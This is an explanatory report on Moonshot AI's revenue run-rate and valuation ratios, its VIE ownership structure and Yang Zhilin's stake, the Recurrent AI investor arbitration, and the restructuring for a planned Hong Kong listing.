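Reports on Moonshot's sales mostly give annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is recent subscription and usage income scaled up to a year. A company that earned $25 million last month would report an ARR of $300 million. LatePost reported that Moonshot's ARR passed $100 million in early March. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) gives $200 million for April and $300 million for June, citing unnamed people. According to 金融界, Bloomberg's sources put ARR above $1 billion by August and expected it to reach perhaps $2 billion by December.

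| ARR | Valuation soon afterwards | Valuation divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million in April | $20 billion in May | 100 |
| $300 million in June | $35 billion in July | 117 |
| $1 billion in August | $50 billion by October | 50 |

At a ratio of 100, investors pay $100 for each dollar of yearly sales at the current pace. Even if a fifth of those sales were profit, they would be paying 500 times profit, which makes sense only if sales grow very quickly. A higher ratio means the price depends on more growth. Moonshot's sales did grow quickly, and the May valuation was only 20 times the ARR reported for August. The last round's ratio was half of May's, although the valuation had more than doubled.

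The ratio cannot show whether Moonshot is profitable, and ARR is an unreliable denominator. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* explains that companies use the abbreviation in two senses. The older sense, annual recurring revenue, covers subscriptions that customers tend to renew. The looser sense, annual run rate, annualizes all recent income, including income from one-off projects. Reports on Moonshot do not make clear which sense the company uses.

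Moonshot's listed rivals show that ARR can be much higher than the revenue in a company's accounts. Z.ai had revenue of 954 million yuan, about $140 million, in the first half of 2026, and reported ARR of $1.6 billion for August. MiniMax had revenue of $117 million and then ARR above $800 million. Both may have grown very fast over the summer, but annualizing a single good month also treats a burst of demand as if it would last a year. Moonshot's August figure came just after its most successful launch, when demand was so heavy that the company had stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power.

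That shortage is also a reason to worry about costs. Unlike an ordinary software company, Moonshot needs more computing for every additional request. Huang Lichong, a Hong Kong financier, told 金融界 that the figure to watch was gross profit after deducting cloud costs, the cost of running the models and sales partners' cut. There are no reliable public figures for any of these.

Z.ai and MiniMax, whose share prices change daily, also offer a comparison. On 8 October, Z.ai's market value was about $40 billion, or 25 times its August ARR, and MiniMax's was a little over $9 billion, or about 12 times. Moonshot's last round valued it at $50 billion, or 50 times. Z.ai's value had fallen from $66 billion in early September, while Moonshot's price was still the one it had asked for in July, because private companies aren't repriced between rounds. At Z.ai's ratio, Moonshot's August ARR would justify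 a valuation of about $25 billion. Justifying $50 billion would take either a much higher ratio than Z.ai's or the $2 billion of ARR that Moonshot's investors were expecting by December.

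## Who controls Moonshot AI: founders, investors and regulators

Yang Zhilin owns about 51.8% of Moonshot AI's company in mainland China, Caixin Global reported in September 2026. The figure comes from corporate filings, so it is better documented than almost anything else about Moonshot's ownership. It does not cover the separate Cayman Islands company in which Moonshot's early investors bought their shares.

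### Why 51.8% is not Yang's share of the business

For decades, Chinese start-ups have raised dollars through a red-chip structure, in which a company registered outside China holds a business inside it. Foreign funds like this because they get dollar shares under a familiar legal system and can later sell them on a foreign stock exchange. But Chinese law limits foreign ownership of some internet businesses, so the offshore company often controls the Chinese one by contract instead of owning it. The Chinese company is then called a variable interest entity, or VIE. TNW's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, says Moonshot used a VIE structure.

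In the usual arrangement, founders and investors hold shares in the Cayman company, which owns a subsidiary in China. The subsidiary signs contracts with the Chinese operating company, which runs the business. Under one contract, the operating company pays its profits to the subsidiary as fees. Under others, the operating company's registered shareholders, usually the founders, give the subsidiary their voting rights and promise to sell it their shares on demand for a token price.

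Suppose a founder is registered as owning 60% of the Chinese company but owns only 20% of the Cayman company. If the business makes $100 million and the contracts pass all of it to the Cayman company, the founder's share is $20 million, not $60 million.

Yang's previous company, Recurrent AI, probably works this way. According to DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？*, Recurrent AI's three founders are each registered as owning 27.19% of its Chinese company. That leaves 18% for everyone else, which is implausibly little for investors who put in nearly $100 million, unless they hold their shares elsewhere.

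Yang's share of Moonshot isn't public, but a Reuters report allows a rough estimate. AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026), which carries the report, cites one person as saying that 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares could be worth more than $700 million at a $30 billion valuation, or about 2.3% of the company. All the original shares would then make up only about 22% of the company, because later rounds diluted them. Recurrent AI received 9.5% of the original shares, which leaves about 20% of today's company for Yang, his co-founders and any other original shareholders. The estimate depends on one unnamed person's figures, and Yang may have received new shares since. Still, only a very large later grant would bring him close to 51.8%.

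Yang's registered holding gives him some practical power, because in a dispute the offshore shareholders might have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the contracts against him. But the holding doesn't entitle him to half the profits.

### Votes, board seats and vetoes

Moonshot has not published its shareholder agreement. Without it, outsiders can't tell from the size of each stake how many directors Alibaba or Tencent can appoint, what those companies can veto, or whether Yang's shares carry extra votes.

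Alibaba does not include a proportion of Moonshot's losses in its own results, but this is poor evidence that it lacks influence over the company. Under the American accounting rules Alibaba follows, how a company records preferred shares depends largely on how much they resemble ordinary shares.

Investors have some formal say. In July 2026 Moonshot sent them a shareholder resolution asking them to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*. The article does not specify the majority required or whether any one investor could block the plan. The listing was easy to agree to because it gives early investors a way to sell, so this vote would reveal less about who is in charge than a vote on something investors disliked.

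### The Recurrent AI arbitration

The clearest case of investors asserting rights against Yang concerns their contracts with his previous company, Recurrent AI. In November 2024 five of its seven investors began arbitration in Hong Kong against Yang and Zhang Yutao, Moonshot's chief technology officer. Arbitration is private, so most of what is known about the case comes from the parties' public remarks and from leaks.

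The investors allege that the two men raised money for Moonshot and founded it before obtaining consent waivers, in which investors agree in writing not to enforce a contractual right. In this case, the right might have barred the founders from starting a new company.

Sources disagree about who the five are. The best list comes from the Chinese outlet Waves, which broke the story. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* gives the names in English: GSR Ventures, Eminence Ventures, Boyu Capital, WestSummit Capital and Zoo Capital. TechNode lists the same five but transliterates some of the Chinese names, giving Eminence as Jingya and WestSummit as Huashan. Caixin Global includes 5Y Capital, which is on neither list.

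Sun (2024), in *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off*, names Sequoia China, now HongShan, as a claimant. This is very unlikely, because HongShan was one of Moonshot's first backers. Recurrent AI reportedly had seven investors, and five of them were claimants. The other two were probably HongShan and ZhenFund, which both backed Yang at Recurrent AI and again at Moonshot.

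Pandaily also lists Recurrent AI itself as a claimant. It may not have been one from the start, but it has certainly joined the accusers since. Yang and Zhang Yutao are still directors of its holding company, according to Reuters, which puts them in an odd position.

The founders' lawyer, David Morrison of the firm MinterEllison, answered that the case had no legal or factual basis. TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Faces Arbitration by Former Investors, Defense Lawyer to File Counterclaim* (2024) says he promised a counterclaim, but this looks like a mistranslation, as the Chinese reports use a word that means a defence.

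Yang gave a fuller reply in December 2024, which the newspaper Beijing Business Today quoted. He said he had agreed with Recurrent AI's chief executive, Chen Qicong, in February 2023 to set up Moonshot as a separate company, and that Recurrent AI would receive some of Moonshot's shares for free. Recurrent AI's board then approved the arrangement, and every director signed, including those appointed by outside investors. A contract between the two companies released Yang and Zhang Yutao from their duty to work full time for Recurrent AI.

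Zhu Xiaohu, the managing partner of GSR Ventures, said within half an hour that Yang had avoided all the key questions. According to Zhu, Moonshot had begun as a project inside Recurrent AI, and the board did not sign its resolution until January 2024. By then Moonshot had raised money from outside investors and launched Kimi.

Both men could be telling the truth about the signatures. In the passages the newspaper quoted, Yang gave a date for his agreement with Chen but not for the board's resolution, so the directors may all have signed long after the company was founded. The investors say they had not waived their own rights, while Yang says the directors approved. A director whom an investor appoints can vote on the company's business without necessarily giving up the investor's own rights. Yang says he completed every step that Recurrent AI's investment agreements required. Those agreements,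 which are not public, would show whether a board vote was enough.

### Zhang Yutong's shares

Zhu has directed most of his anger at Zhang Yutong, who is now Moonshot's president. She is not the chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao. Zhang Yutong joined GSR Ventures in 2011, invested in Recurrent AI in 2016 and became a managing partner alongside Zhu in 2020.

On 5 December 2024 Zhu accused her of concealing a grant of 9 million free Moonshot shares, or 14% of the company, while she was still at GSR. Recurrent AI had received only 9.5%. Zhu said she had held the shares from Moonshot's first day and had signed Recurrent AI's resolution approving the spin-off without telling the other shareholders. In his view, this breached her duties to both Recurrent AI's shareholders and the investors in GSR's funds, and could make the resolution invalid. He said GSR had dismissed her over it. Reports in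 April 2024 had said she left for personal career reasons.

Yang defended the grant, saying he had little experience in business strategy or fundraising and had invited Zhang Yutong to join as a co-founder to make up for this. The shares were her pay for long-term work. A person close to Moonshot told Beijing Business Today that she had to stay four years and meet performance targets to receive them all, whereas Recurrent AI got its shares at once and was free to sell them.

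This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the shares were free, since start-ups often pay co-founders this way, but it does not address the charge of concealment. That charge depends on whether Zhang Yutong held Moonshot shares while she was a GSR partner and, if so, whether she told GSR. Neither Yang nor Moonshot has said when she joined Moonshot, and the company's earlier statements make the date harder to work out. In February 2024, while still at GSR, she reportedly played a central part in bringing in Alibaba, but after she left GSR that spring, Moonshot said she had not officially taken a job at Moonshot.

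Zhu's account also conflicts with a Reuters report that Zhang Yutong resigned as a director of Recurrent AI in 2022. If she did, she could hardly have signed a board resolution as a director in January 2024. She may have left one Recurrent AI company's board and stayed on another's, or one of the dates may be wrong. If she left every Recurrent AI board in 2022, Zhu's argument that her conflict of interest invalidated the resolution largely fails. His complaint about her duties at GSR would still stand, because she worked there until 2024.

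Zhang Yutong has not responded to Reuters's questions, and Reuters could not establish whether she has ever commented publicly. No published document confirms the 14% figure.

### From the tribunal to settlement talks

In December 2024 Zhu offered to settle with Yang and the founding team if Zhang Yutong apologised publicly, and said the shares did not matter to him. The parties did not settle. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that by late February 2025 both sides had paid their fees to the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre, which had formed a tribunal. Yang had offered to give up some of his shares, but fewer than the investors wanted.

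On 11 March 2026 Recurrent AI's lawyers made further accusations in a letter to Moonshot's investors. They alleged that Yang and Zhang Yutao had enriched themselves at Recurrent AI's expense. They also alleged that somebody had moved servers containing important language-model data to a Moonshot subsidiary in April 2023 without permission, and that other data had been deleted in September 2024 on Zhang Yutao's instructions. The letter contained no evidence for these claims, and Reuters, which saw it, could not verify them. Recurrent AI and its investors were also considering a separate case against Zhang Yutong in the Cayman Islands.

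The case was still in arbitration in October 2026, but AsiaOne reported on the 12th that the two sides were discussing a settlement. The people who described the talks did not know whether a deal was close.

Recurrent AI and its investors want compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares. Recurrent AI has already received 9.5%, which would bring the total to exactly 20%, so the claimants may consider that the fair price of the spin-off. The claim's estimated value of $700 million is based on a June valuation. At the $50 billion valuation of Moonshot's latest round, the claim would be worth roughly $1 billion.

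Even if the claimants won everything and took it in shares, they would gain only about 2% of today's Moonshot, too little to change who controls it. The dispute mostly threatens the timetable for the listing, because an unresolved claim about how the company began would be awkward to explain to new shareholders. A person with knowledge of the dispute told Reuters that it could complicate the listing but was not expected to stop it. The risk of delay gives Yang a reason to settle before the listing and the claimants a reason to ask for more.

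### Dismantling the offshore structure

Chinese regulators have changed Moonshot's ownership more than any investor in this dispute has. A Chinese company that wants to list in Hong Kong needs clearance from the China Securities Regulatory Commission. TNW reports that under the commission's revised rules, a company with an offshore variable interest entity (VIE) structure must justify keeping it, and that the commission prefers companies based on the mainland.

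Moonshot first asked for a waiver. There is no report of a formal refusal, but officials made clear that an exemption was unlikely. Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported that the company emailed its shareholders in the week of 19 May 2026 to say it would start dismantling the structure. Moonshot had evidently wanted to keep the structure, but gave it up for the sake of the Hong Kong listing.

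The overhaul has taken longer than some reports imply. In *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, Osawa cited LatePost's report of 2 September that Moonshot had submitted its application, and described the overhaul as already complete. Eight days later DoNews, citing the South China Morning Post, said the overhaul was not finished. On 13 November the Wall Street Journal still described it as a plan. Moonshot therefore seems to have applied before it finished transferring its shareholders.

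The company aims to list in the first quarter of 2027. China Money Network put the target at $3 billion in September, and by October Bloomberg's sources put it as high as $5 billion. The South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot might later list in Shanghai, which would bring it further under mainland supervision. An unnamed insider denied this the same day, according to DoNews.

### What changes for foreign shareholders

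Under the plan the Wall Street Journal described, Moonshot will buy back the early investors' shares in the Cayman company, and the investors will put the money into its main operating company in China. The Cayman company will then stop operating. 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) notes that the difficult part is transferring each investor's rights to the Chinese company.

The price of the buyback is one difficulty. Suppose a fund paid $15 million for what is now 5% of Moonshot, worth $2.5 billion at the latest valuation. If Moonshot buys the shares at today's price, it needs $2.5 billion, at least briefly, and the fund may owe tax on nearly all of that even though it still owns 5% of the same business. If Moonshot pays only the original $15 million, the fund must be allowed to buy 5% of the Chinese company for that amount, a tiny fraction of what new investors pay. The reports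 do not say which price Moonshot will use.

The foreign investors will benefit from owning part of the business itself, rather than depending on contracts that a Chinese court might decline to enforce. But they will give up shares governed by Cayman law and will have to renegotiate any special rights under Chinese law. Preferred shares normally convert to ordinary shares when a company lists, so this loss matters most if the listing is delayed or fails. Investors would then hold shares in an unlisted Chinese company and have to get their money out through China's currency controls.

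Moonshot may be trying to reduce the effect of this. 钛媒体 reports that investors may still be able to deal in dollars through entities outside the mainland. TNW noted in May that Moonshot had not said whether it would convert its dollar funding rounds into yuan.

Neither outlet mentions a cap on the foreign share of Moonshot. China's general limits on foreign ownership of internet businesses could still apply, depending on which licences the company needs. If they do, Moonshot's foreign investors might be unable to move all of their holdings directly into the Chinese company. That would be one reason to keep an offshore route open, though this is a guess.

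### State-backed shareholders

杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*, relays a Financial Times report from August that Moonshot was also taking money from several large state-backed investors in the hope of winning approval for the listing. 杨's account does not name the investors, but the state-owned China Mobile had joined the May round.

The state's stakes in Moonshot are probably small. Investors in the May round bought about 10% of the company in total, and China Mobile was one of several, along with Meituan's fund. There is no report of China Mobile having a board seat or a veto. The state can still influence Moonshot because the company cannot list without the regulators' consent. Regulators have already used that power to make Moonshot restructure its ownership, and they will keep that power until the listing goes through.
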